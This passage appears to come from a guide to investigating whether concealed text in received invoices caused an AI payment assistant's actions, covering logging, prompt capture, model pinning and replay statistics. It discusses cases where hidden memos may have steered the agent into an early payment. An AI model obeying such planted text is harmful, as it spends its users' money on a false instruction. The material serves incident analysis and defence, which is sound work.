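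| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The text was present in the record | Received bytes, with their hash, source and time of arrival, and the position of the text in them |
| The model read it | The exact prompt, and the position of the text in it |
| It caused the action | Reruns with and without the text, on the same model with the same settings |

The first claim is easy to support if the assistant kept the received bytes. It doesn't imply the second, since the filter may have removed the text. For INV-2041, the log shows that the platform sent all five concealed items and that none of them reached the prompt. They can't have influenced the model through that prompt, so there is nothing to rerun. The memo did reach the clerk's screen and could have influenced the clerk.

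Saying that the model read a piece of text can only mean that the text was part of its input. The assistant's log shows what the assistant sent to the model's provider. If the provider cleans the input before passing it to the model, as some appear to do with invisible characters, the model received less than the log shows.

A log alone can't establish the third claim if a model made the decision. Wang and colleagues class such dependence as inferred, because establishing it takes a replay or similar test. The model's own explanation is only a declared record, so it doesn't establish the dependence either. Wang and colleagues make an exception for steps that ordinary code starts in response to an event. If the assistant's scheduler pays every invoice on its due date, the log can record the due date as the cause of the timing without a replay.

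For reruns, the assistant has to store the prompt, the exact model version, the settings for randomness and output length, the tool definitions, and every tool result that came before the action. A name such as "the latest version" isn't specific enough, because the provider may later replace the model it refers to. If the old version is no longer available, reruns on its successor show only how the successor handles the text.

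Rerunning a system with all the same settings doesn't reproduce a run exactly. Lim and colleagues fixed the random seed and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, but the share of completed tasks in a group still varied between repetitions, with a standard deviation of up to 4.1 percentage points. An analyst should therefore report how often an incident recurs across replays, rather than a single replay that happened to repeat it.

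In the September example, 90% of the runs with the memo led to an early payment, compared with 5% of those without it. Out of 100 runs with the memo, 90 lead to early payment, and at most 5 of these would have done so anyway. Leaving aside sampling error, the memo was therefore necessary in at least 85 of the 90, or 94%. This is a strong reason to blame the memo for the September payment, though it remains a probability about one past event. It also doesn't show that the memo justified the payment, because a false statement can cause an action without supporting it, as Wang and colleagues point out.
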